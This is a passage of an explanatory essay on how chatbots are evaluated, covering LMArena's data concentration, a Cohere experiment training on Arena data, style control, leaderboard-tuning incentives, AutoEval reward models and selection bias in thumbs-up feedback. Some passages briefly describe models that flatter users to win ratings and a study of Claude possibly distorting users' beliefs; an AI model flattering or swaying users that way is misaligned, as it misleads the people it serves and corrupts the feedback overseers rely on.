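*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had 29.7% between them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs.

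These figures understate how many prompts the largest developers saw. Every battle has two models, so a developer with 20.4% of all appearances would be in about 37% of battles if the site paired models at random. Private variants also bring in more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. The estimates cover the prompts developers could have collected and don't show how many they used for training.

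Old prompts are useful partly because users repeat themselves. The researchers examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere and found that an average of about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Memorising prompts would probably help a model less than learning which subjects come up and what kind of answer voters like.

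### The ArenaHard experiment

To measure the value of Arena data, the researchers further trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 in total. The copies differed only in how many of those examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered instruction following, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

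The main test was ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts chosen from those Arena users had written. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the winner. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Arena's share of the training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
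| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 205 Elo points. Three-quarters of that gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. MMLU scores fell slightly, and the researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. One multiple-choice test is weak evidence for that, because a model could get much better at writing letters or explaining code without answering more of those questions correctly. Arena battles also include answers from some of the strongest models. If the copies learned from those answers, part of the gain may have come from imitating better models.

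LMArena objected that the experiment doesn't support any claim about Arena scores, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. ArenaHard does track Arena's ranking closely. LMSYS reported 89.1% agreement with the English ranking when it introduced the test, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a correlation of 98.6%. But agreement across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would improve as much with human voters as with GPT-4o.

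A direct test of how much Arena data could raise an Arena score would be to put the three copies on Arena and let people vote. LMArena ran a similar test to compare reward models. It used several of them to train versions of Llama 3.1 8B and collected 12,190 votes on the results.

### Practice or cheating

Arena's organisers defend this use of their data much as they defend private testing. They argue that training on the data helps developers give users what they prefer, and that any developer could have collected it in the same way (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025, *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*).

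Dominguez-Olmedo accepts part of this argument. Training on the exact questions in a test is clearly a problem, but he thinks training on the kind of task it measures can be a legitimate way to improve a model. The comparison becomes unfair when some developers can train on such tasks much more than others. He therefore proposes that Arena release all its data, so that any extra data a rich developer collected would add little.

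Arena publishes votes but withholds full conversations for privacy and "methodological reasons". Developers can't train a reward model on the votes without the text of the answers.

The organisers' defence seems stronger for training on prompts than for training on votes. A model trained on real requests for cover letters will probably write better cover letters, which will benefit its users. But votes also reward features that may not make an answer more useful, such as length.

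### Length, formatting and tone

Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as LMSYS explained in *Does style matter?* (2024). For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g × z))

where a and b are the models' scores, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the strength of voters' preference for length. To calculate z, LMSYS starts with

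(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and rescales the result. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02 before rescaling, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens both times. Headings, list items and bold phrases each get a similar term.

The software fits g together with the models' scores. Because each model has its own score, g mostly reflects how the results between the same two models change when one writes more or less than usual.

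Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer gains about 43 Elo points and beats an equally good answer 56% of the time. An extra unit of list items adds only about 5 points. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

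The correction lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top-ranked model stayed the same.

Tone also affects votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral answers and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users asking for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

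After LMArena corrected for length and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect than length, so other differences between the answers probably explain much of that 64%. The number of emojis had almost no effect. Correcting for all these features together lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. The original version doesn't correct for tone, flattery or confidence. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, since users may prefer whichever model answers faster.

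The correction can also remove some of the effect of quality. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the calculation may then attribute a vote to length when the voter preferred the reasoning. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

Style control adjusts the leaderboard scores without changing the votes themselves. A reward model trained on the raw votes will therefore learn to favour long answers unless the developer makes a separate correction. The resulting chat model will give users longer answers but may gain little on the corrected leaderboard.

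### A race that may never settle

How much a developer gains from tuning a model for a leaderboard depends on what its rivals do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed quality and can tune it for the test, with diminishing returns. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of tuning.

They proved that the game can reach a stable outcome only if nobody tunes, in which case the models rank in order of quality. That outcome is stable if, for every model below first place,

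cost of overtaking the model above ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

If first place is worth $1 million more than second, a second-placed developer that could take the lead by spending $100,000 on tuning would do so. The original leader has the better model, so it could match the challenger's score with less tuning and regain first place. The challenger would then have spent $100,000 without gaining anything and would do better to stop. Once it stopped, the leader would have no reason to tune either, and the challenger could try again.

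The paper's abstract states as fact that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, but the proof holds only if overtaking is easy for at least one developer. That seems likely on Arena, where small gaps separate many of the top models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that the top was becoming more crowded, which should make overtaking even easier.

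Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, but kept their distinct strengths. So far, competition doesn't seem to have made the models interchangeable. The researchers can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from tuning for votes and how much developers would have made anyway.

Chen and colleagues recommend tune-before-test, in which the organiser gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring any of them. They tested it with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, a model would have needed only 18 additional training steps to overtake the next, compared with 384,668 after 3,000 shared steps. Both numbers are estimates from fitted curves, and the experiment used size as a stand-in for quality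 within a single family of models.

Arena could hardly use this method. It can't train a proprietary model without access to the model's parameters, and even if it could, its voters would be judging a version that nobody else could use. Releasing all the data would be more practical, though it would put developers on equal terms only if they all trained on it.

### A reward model that votes

Arena uses votes for training too. The reward models it introduced in July 2026 are part of a system called AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour. Arena describes four steps:

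1. The system samples a prompt and an answer from real battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompt.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability, such as 70% for the new model, which counts as a fractional vote.
4. The usual ranking calculation combines these fractional votes with people's votes on other models.

Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted on the new model.

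To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking based on people's votes. In pairwise comparisons, AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. Many gaps are smaller than 10 points. In Arena's mid-2025 example, neighbouring models between second and tenth place were less than 5 points apart on average.

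These tests measure agreement with human votes, so they can't reveal a distortion that the votes and the reward model share. A fake vote on the leaderboard mainly affects the two models in that battle, but in a reward model's training data it affects the prediction for any similar answer, including answers from models built after the vote. A few thousand fake votes among millions would probably make little difference, but a preference that most voters share, such as one for longer answers, would affect many predictions.

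Human voters' random mistakes tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but a reward model that overrates cheerful answers will do so on every prompt. Collecting more fractional votes therefore makes the score more precise without removing this error. Style control may remove some of it, since Arena says AutoEval follows its usual ranking method, but only for the features that style control measures.

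Arena acknowledges several difficulties in training the reward model. People's tastes change, a tie can mean that both answers were good or both were bad, and a vote at the end of a long conversation may reflect something much earlier in it. Arena does not discuss fraudulent votes.

A developer with enough data could also train its own imitation of Arena's reward model and tune a chat model to score well on it, without casting any votes. People's votes should eventually correct a provisional score that is too high. But Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before paying for a full test, so a model that the reward model underrates might never receive the votes that would correct its score.

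## Who votes and who leaves feedback

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, so the ratings depend on who chooses to click as well as on how good the answers are. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 6% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 users, 80 click thumbs-up and 120 click thumbs-down, so only 40% of the ratings are positive even though 80% of users are satisfied.

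Now suppose the company makes the thumbs-up button easier to find, and 3% of satisfied users click it. That gives 240 positive ratings out of 360, or 67%. The ratings seem to show a big improvement, though users are no more satisfied.

Statisticians call this error selection bias. It arises when the people who respond differ from those who don't in the thing being measured. If q is the share of users who are satisfied, s is the rate at which satisfied users click and d is the rate at which dissatisfied users click, then

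share of ratings that are positive = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × d)

The same formula is simpler as a ratio:

positive ratings / negative ratings = (satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (s / d)

In the first example, satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied users four to one but click only a sixth as often. Four times one-sixth is two-thirds, so the chatbot gets two thumbs-up for every three thumbs-down.

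Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce the error. With ten million users, the chatbot would get 200,000 ratings, and 40% of them would still be positive. The ratings don't show how large the error is either. The 40% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied ones click six times as often, or that 40% are satisfied and everybody clicks at the same rate.

Comparisons between two models are safer, but only if s/d, the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate, is the same for both. Suppose model A satisfies 80% of users and model B satisfies 75%. Satisfied users click 1% of the time for A and 2% for B, because B flatters them. If dissatisfied users click 6% of the time for both, A gets 40% positive ratings and B gets 50%.

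Some topics also attract more ratings than others. Suppose half of all conversations are about code, where 70% go well, and half are about letters, where 90% go well. If people rate the coding conversations four times as often, 74% of ratings will be positive instead of 80%, even if the raters on each topic are typical of everyone who asks about it.

The real errors could be large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a chatbot-like product whose ratings were 34% positive when its true quality was 83%. By the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to click more than nine times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap. But the example comes from Morandi and Viswanathan's earlier description of their method, and the new paper tests the method on simulated clicks, so the example is weak evidence of how large the bias usually is.

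### Arena's voters

Arena's voters select themselves too, because they have to seek out a website for comparing AI models. Chiang and colleagues, who founded the site, expected its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" keen to try the latest models. This was their judgement, not a survey result.

Arena's public records aren't enough to establish who votes. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the log of votes from 2023 and 2024 gives each voter a scrambled identifier based on a network address and doesn't include age or occupation. Someone who votes at home and at work could count as two people, and colleagues who share an office connection could count as one. The most active 1% of these identifiers, a few thousand addresses, cast 22% of the votes that the study analysed.

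The voters are spread across many countries and languages, but not in proportion to the world's population. By January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, while Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each had less than 2%. The share in other languages has grown a lot since then. Arena's release of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 covers 126 language labels. In its analysis of that release, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gave English, Polish, Russian and Chinese their own categories and grouped the rest as "other". Polish presumably got its own category because it had many votes, though far more people speak Spanish or Hindi.

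Arena's leaderboard for models that search the web also has users in many countries, but few per country on average. *Search Arena* (2025) reports 11,650 users in 136 countries, or about 86 in each. Technology comparisons made up 22% of their English prompts and market analysis 12%, the two largest groups.

How varied the subjects look depends on how finely researchers divide them. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics and took it as a sign of diversity that the largest made up only about 1% of the total. But they counted Python games, database queries and C++ programming as separate topics. When *Who Defines "Best"?* grouped 400 narrow topics from the 2025 data into broader ones, software accounted for 30% of prompts.

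Some visitors are clearly testing the models. The 2025 data include more than 1,000 prompts that contain only a greeting, such as "hi there", and 205 versions of a question about how many r's are in "strawberry". People chose a winner in 79% of the battles that began with a greeting, compared with 72.5% of all battles, though it is hard to see what most of them based that choice on. Greetings make up less than 1% of the data, so they can't have much effect on the ranking, but they fit the founders' description of hobbyists trying out new models.

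An unusual group of voters can still produce a useful ranking for people like themselves. A software company might learn more from Arena's voters than from a representative sample of the public.

### Voters compared with experts

Chiang and colleagues also checked whether Arena's voters judge well. They took 160 random battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced a weaker model, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table shows how often the judges agreed:

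| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters and first expert | Voters and second expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The founders concluded that the votes were of decent quality. These percentages look better than they are, however, because everyone usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama, voters favoured it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Ignoring ties, two people who picked winners at those rates without reading the answers would agree

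0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.75

or 75% of the time, slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. In the other three comparisons between voters and experts, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than this calculation predicts. The experts themselves did only moderately better, agreeing with each other 11 points more than predicted on one opponent and 4 points more on the other.

A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer an expert would choose. A ranking averages thousands of votes, and here the voters and the experts put the same model first. But the voters' 81% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 250 Elo points over Llama, smaller than the roughly 330 and 370 points that correspond to the experts' 87% and 89%.

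Chiang and colleagues blame most of the extra disagreement on voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Overlooked errors could do more harm than random mistakes because they favor the model whose errors are most convincing. If two models are closely matched, this could put the less accurate one ahead. The experiment can't show how often this happens, since GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than both opponents.

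### Voters who become harder to please

The people who vote also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that period. For a given pair, the share of voters who clicked "both are bad" rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

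The rise in "both are bad" votes may partly reflect harsher newcomers, but existing voters also became harsher. The chance that someone's first vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by about 1.3 percentage points for each month later they joined. Among identifiers that the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 points a month. These returning voters were only 6% of identifiers but cast 29% of the votes.

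The change was nearly as large after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' subject, language and difficulty, so harder questions don't seem to explain much of it. The most likely explanation is that people had got used to better models and expected more.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. A thumbs-down in a chat product is more like a "both are bad" vote than a choice between two answers, so users may give an unchanged chatbot more and more thumbs-down because other chatbots have improved. This is an inference, since the study did not include thumbs ratings.

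### How rarely people click

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports one of the few measured rates of explicit feedback. The Google team studied an assistant that helps the company's own programmers write code and has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. Over nine weeks, 372 randomly chosen programmers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and wrote about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 replies (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

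Each conversation had one user, so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers rated anything in nine weeks, even though the study included only people who used the assistant more than ten times. Nam and colleagues think programmers have little reason to interrupt their work to give a rating. People who chat for fun might give ratings more often, or they might care even less about improving the product.

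OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published a comparable rate for their public chatbots. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found no freely available information on how many people rate ChatGPT's answers or who they are, so in May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, AI forums and a site that pays people to answer surveys.

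More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. These figures don't describe ChatGPT's raters in general, since the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback. Comparisons within the group are more informative. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or down, and people with experience of other AI tools were more likely to have written a comment, though both links were weak.

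Of the roughly 400 survey respondents who had used ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Google's programmers rated only one conversation in 50. The difference between the products may explain part of the gap, but the survey probably also attracted people who rate unusually often, and some of them may have overestimated how often they do.

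The survey also suggests that some users don't leave feedback for reasons unrelated to satisfaction. Of the 78 respondents who didn't report giving any feedback through the site, about a third said they hadn't known they could, which was the most common reason.

### Complaints and thanks

People also react to answers in the messages they type next, and these reactions are mostly negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations, satisfaction in 5,447, and neither in the other 87%. In Google's data, about 7% of the programmers' messages sounded negative and 1% sounded positive.

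This does not show that most users were unhappy. Users have more reason to complain than to say thanks, because a complaint can get them a better answer. *WildFeedback* also counted requests such as "revise it" as dissatisfaction, though someone might ask for changes to a letter she already likes. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are also more likely to click a thumb. That seems plausible, but typed complaints are poor evidence for it, because clicking thumbs-down doesn't usually get the user a better answer.

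Negative remarks come more often from longer conversations. At Google, conversations that sounded negative overall had about ten messages on average, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of hand-labelled messages, found that complaints were common later in a conversation and praise was rare. Problems make a conversation longer, which gives the user more chances to complain. The same study found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, perhaps because some users are especially grateful when a chatbot agrees to an offensive request.

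Satisfied users also complain, although the formula at the start of this section assumes that they don't. In two surveys of software users, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that positive comments were a good sign of high satisfaction, but negative comments were a poor sign of low satisfaction. Many people who gave the product a high score still wrote about something they disliked, probably hoping somebody would fix it. If people use thumbs-down in the same way, some negative ratings come from satisfied users.

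Other dissatisfied users leave without complaining. Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose messages had sounded more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. If many users leave this way, the ratings improve because fewer dissatisfied users remain. In the example, 80% of users are satisfied and click at a rate of 1%, while the other 20% are dissatisfied and click at a rate of 6%. If half of the dissatisfied users stopped using the chatbot, the share of positive ratings would rise from 40% to 57%.

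Changes in who gives ratings also make trends hard to study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or decisions. To cover a whole year, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps those longer than unrated ones. The share of rated conversations with such problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June.

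The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or only the raters had changed. They point out that as models get better at basic tasks, fewer people will complain about failures, and other kinds of conversation will make up more of the rated sample. Suppose 90 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves those complaints, the other ten conversations rise from 10% of the sample to 18%, even though their number stays the same.

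### How the buttons affect who clicks

The design of a feedback button can affect the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users differently. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features, including ChatGPT, Google Search and Amazon's shopping assistant. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

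Some products asked for both positive and negative feedback on their website but only for negative feedback on a phone. If 80% of users are satisfied on both, the website might show 67% positive ratings, as in the earlier example, while the phone version would show none. That is an extreme case, but even a small difference between the two could mislead a company that combines their ratings. If more people switched to their phones, the combined share of positive ratings would fall even if the AI hadn't changed.

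Many feedback buttons are also easy to miss. Some appear only when the user moves the mouse over an answer or presses and holds it on a phone. Frik and colleagues, two of whom work for eBay, tested their own feedback tool on 13 eBay users. All 13 noticed thumbs buttons below an answer, but some overlooked those on top of an image. When buttons are hidden, feedback probably comes mostly from frequent users, who have had time to find them, and people annoyed enough to look for them.

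Users may not report serious problems with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a harmful answer or a technical fault, some ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. They saw the thumbs as a vote on whether an answer was helpful. A company that counts only thumbs-down votes could therefore miss some of the worst answers, even if it gets many complaints about dull ones.

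Users can also disagree about what they are rating. When a feature produced text along with a list of products, some people thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to the list, and others thought they referred to the text or the whole feature. A developer that treats every click as a judgement of the text would train its model partly on ratings of the list or the whole feature.

These tests show which buttons people notice and understand, but not how many would click them in everyday use. The participants knew the researchers wanted them to leave feedback, and all were aged 36 to 70. To measure how the design affects ratings, a company could show two designs to random groups of users and compare how many people clicked each thumb. Large companies routinely run such experiments, so some probably know the answer already.

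ChatGPT has also asked people who requested a second answer to rate it, and 63% of the people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had done so. These ratings compare two answers, as Arena's votes do, which avoids some of the problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But they come only from people who asked for another answer, often because they didn't like the first. The results may therefore reflect how well a model recovers from a bad answer more than how good its answers usually are.

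### The parallel with online reviews

Researchers have studied selection bias in online shopping reviews for much longer than in AI preference votes. A product's star ratings often cluster at five stars and one star, with few in between. A common explanation is that delighted and angry customers are more likely to write a review than those who thought the product was fine. People also tend to buy things they expect to like, which helps explain why five-star reviews usually outnumber one-star reviews.

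The same may be true of chatbots, but thumbs ratings can't show it, because they have no middle option. A user who found an answer brilliant and one who found it acceptable both click thumbs-up. Morandi and Viswanathan write that most people who click have strong feelings, but in their experiment they assume biased clicking rather than measure it.

If they are right, most thumbs-up ratings would come from a small share of satisfied users. Suppose 10% of users are delighted and 5% of them click thumbs-up, while 70% are merely content and 0.5% of them do. The delighted users are an eighth of satisfied users but give 59% of the thumbs-up ratings. A model trained on those ratings would learn more from what delights a few users than from what suits most of them.

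Reviews of a product tend to become more negative over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* cites research finding that early buyers often like a product more than later ones do, and that existing reviews influence who posts next and what they write. The first effect could easily apply to chatbots, whose early users were enthusiasts. The second applies less because users don't normally see other people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

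Average ratings can also rise without a matching rise in quality, as they did sharply in one online marketplace for freelance work, according to the same paper. So a chatbot's ratings aren't necessarily too low, and their error may change from year to year. A company could estimate the error by asking a random sample of its users to rate an answer and comparing their ratings with those that other users gave unprompted.

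## Correcting for users who stay silent

A company that has only voluntary ratings can try to correct them by counting some ratings more than others. This works well if users' silence depends on things the company can see, such as the topic of the conversation, but fails if it depends on whether they liked the answer.

### Counting some ratings more than others

Suppose again that half of all conversations are about code, where 70% go well, and half are about letters, where 90% go well. Users rate 4% of the conversations about code and 1% of those about letters. Out of 10,000 conversations, the company gets 200 ratings on code, 140 of them positive, and 50 on letters, 45 of them positive. Overall, 74% of the ratings are positive, though 80% of the conversations went well.

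One remedy is reweighting, which statisticians call post-stratification. The company sorts all its conversations by topic, including the unrated ones, and works out the share of positive ratings in each topic. It then averages those shares, weighting each topic by its portion of the traffic. In this example, half of 70% plus half of 90% gives the correct 80%. The company could do the same with users' countries or ages if it knew them. Grouping prompts to resist manipulation uses the same arithmetic.

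Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by weighting each rating by 1 divided by the chance that the user would give one. A rating on code had a 4% chance, so it counts as 25 conversations, and a rating on a letter counts as 100. The positive ratings then represent 140 × 25 + 45 × 100 = 8,000 of the 10,000 conversations. This method can also use details that don't sort neatly into groups, such as the length of a conversation. However, unlikely ratings get very large weights, so a single misclick would count as 1,000 conversations if the rating had a one-in-a-thousand chance.

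### When satisfaction decides who clicks

Now suppose that satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 6% of the time, whatever the topic:

| Topic | Satisfied users | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3,500 | 1,500 | 35 | 90 | 28% |
| Letters | 4,500 | 500 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Both | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 120 | 40% |

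Reweighting by topic averages 28% and 60% to get 44%, but the true figure is 80%. Inverse-probability weighting also gives 44% if the company uses each topic's overall rating rate, because the error lies within each topic.

If the company knew the click rates of 1% and 6%, it could give each thumbs-up a weight of 100 and each thumbs-down a weight of about 17, and would get 80%. But to work out those rates, it would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what it was trying to find out. For a topic with n conversations,

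thumbs-up = n × q × s

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × d

where q is the share of satisfied users, and s and d are the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The company has two counts and three unknowns, so the same ratings fit many different levels of satisfaction. It has to bring in information from outside the ratings.

### Making an assumption about click rates

Morandi and Viswanathan bring in an assumption about how people click. Their method, published in May 2026, is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. It has three stages:

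1. Software groups conversations into topics by the similarity of their meaning.
2. A statistical model estimates q, s and d for each topic. It starts from the assumption that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with a wide range around each figure. It assumes very little about q. The model is hierarchical, so topics with few ratings borrow information from the others.
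3. The software averages the estimates of q according to each topic's share of traffic, and gives a 95% interval for the result.

The experiment used simulated clicks, not clicks from real users. Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 had scored each answer out of 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory. By that standard, 62.5% of the answers were satisfactory. They dropped nearly half of the answers because the prompts didn't fit any topic, then simulated clicks on the rest. In each topic, satisfied users clicked between 2% and 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users clicked up to ten times as often.

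| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain share of positive ratings | 26% | 36 points |
| Reweighting by topic | 36% | 26 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 38% | 25 points |
| Assumed click rates | 55% | 8 points |

They then repeated the simulation 50 times with new click rates. The interval from their method contained the true value in all 50 trials, while the interval from reweighting alone never did. But their method's intervals were typically about 40 percentage points wide. In the main trial, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so a company would not have learned whether most of its answers were good.

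The method did worse when the assumption about clicks was wrong. When satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, the plain share of positive ratings was off by 2.5 points, and the correction increased the error to 12.5. When dissatisfied users clicked up to 30 times as often, the correction was off by 13 points, compared with 43 for the plain share.

Those tests were easier than they sound. The simulation drew each topic's ratio on a logarithmic scale, so the typical ratio was about 3 in the "up to 10 times" test, close to the assumed 2.5, and about 5.5 in the "up to 30 times" test. The satisfied users' average click rate was exactly the assumed 7%. The simulated users also rated 17% of answers, compared with 0.6% at Google.

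A real company would have to choose its own starting assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that it count its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and assume that half its users are satisfied. In the example above, 0.8% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 1.2% get a thumbs-down, so the company would assume that satisfied users click 1.6% of the time and dissatisfied users 2.4%. Putting those rates into the formulas gives 50% satisfaction, the figure the company started with. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular because the ranges are wide enough to allow for other values. That is a fair defence of the interval, but the central estimate would still mostly repeat the company's initial guess.

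The method may be more useful for tracking changes. If a company sets its assumptions once and people's clicking habits stay the same, a drop in positive ratings probably means fewer users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged. If they judged 400 random conversations and rated 80% of them good, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. This is much narrower than the 40-point interval, so a company that can pay for such a check might not need the model, though the judges would still have to guess what each user wanted.

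### Recruiting a panel

Researchers can also recruit a panel instead of waiting for volunteers. They set quotas for characteristics such as age and country, ask everyone on the panel for ratings, and reweight the results if some groups are still too large or too small.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Two samples of about 300 people matched the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, the participants talked to 21 models and scored their answers. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Chance probably explains part of these differences, since rankings based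 on 100 random participants were very noisy.

They also tested who benefits when a small group chooses a model for everyone. The American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied when the 100 choosers were all men than when they were representative. All-white choosers did better for the sample as a whole but worse for non-white participants, so the average rating can be good even when a minority is less satisfied.

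PRISM's participants all spoke English, and most were white, Western and educated. Many also talked about values or controversial subjects because the researchers asked them to, so the rankings don't describe everyday use.

Prolific's own project, HUMAINE, is much larger but covers only the United States and Britain. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models and compared them. The researchers then reweighted the results to match census data.

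Age made the most difference. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall and did better with older people.

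Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. The groups also have few votes for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reused the HUMAINE data for 15 models and had only 1,392 votes from one ethnic group, or about 13 per pair. Different age groups may also ask about different things, as they did in PRISM, so age itself may not explain the whole difference.

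Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which benefits if developers decide they need recruited panels. Their conversations do cover subjects that Arena's voters rarely seem to raise. Health was the most common subject, at 13%, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help, whereas software makes up about 30% of Arena's prompts. Even a panel that matches the census may differ from the public in other ways. A 60-year-old who does paid studies online is probably more comfortable with technology than most people that age, and reweighting by age can't correct for that.

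### Scale's leaderboard

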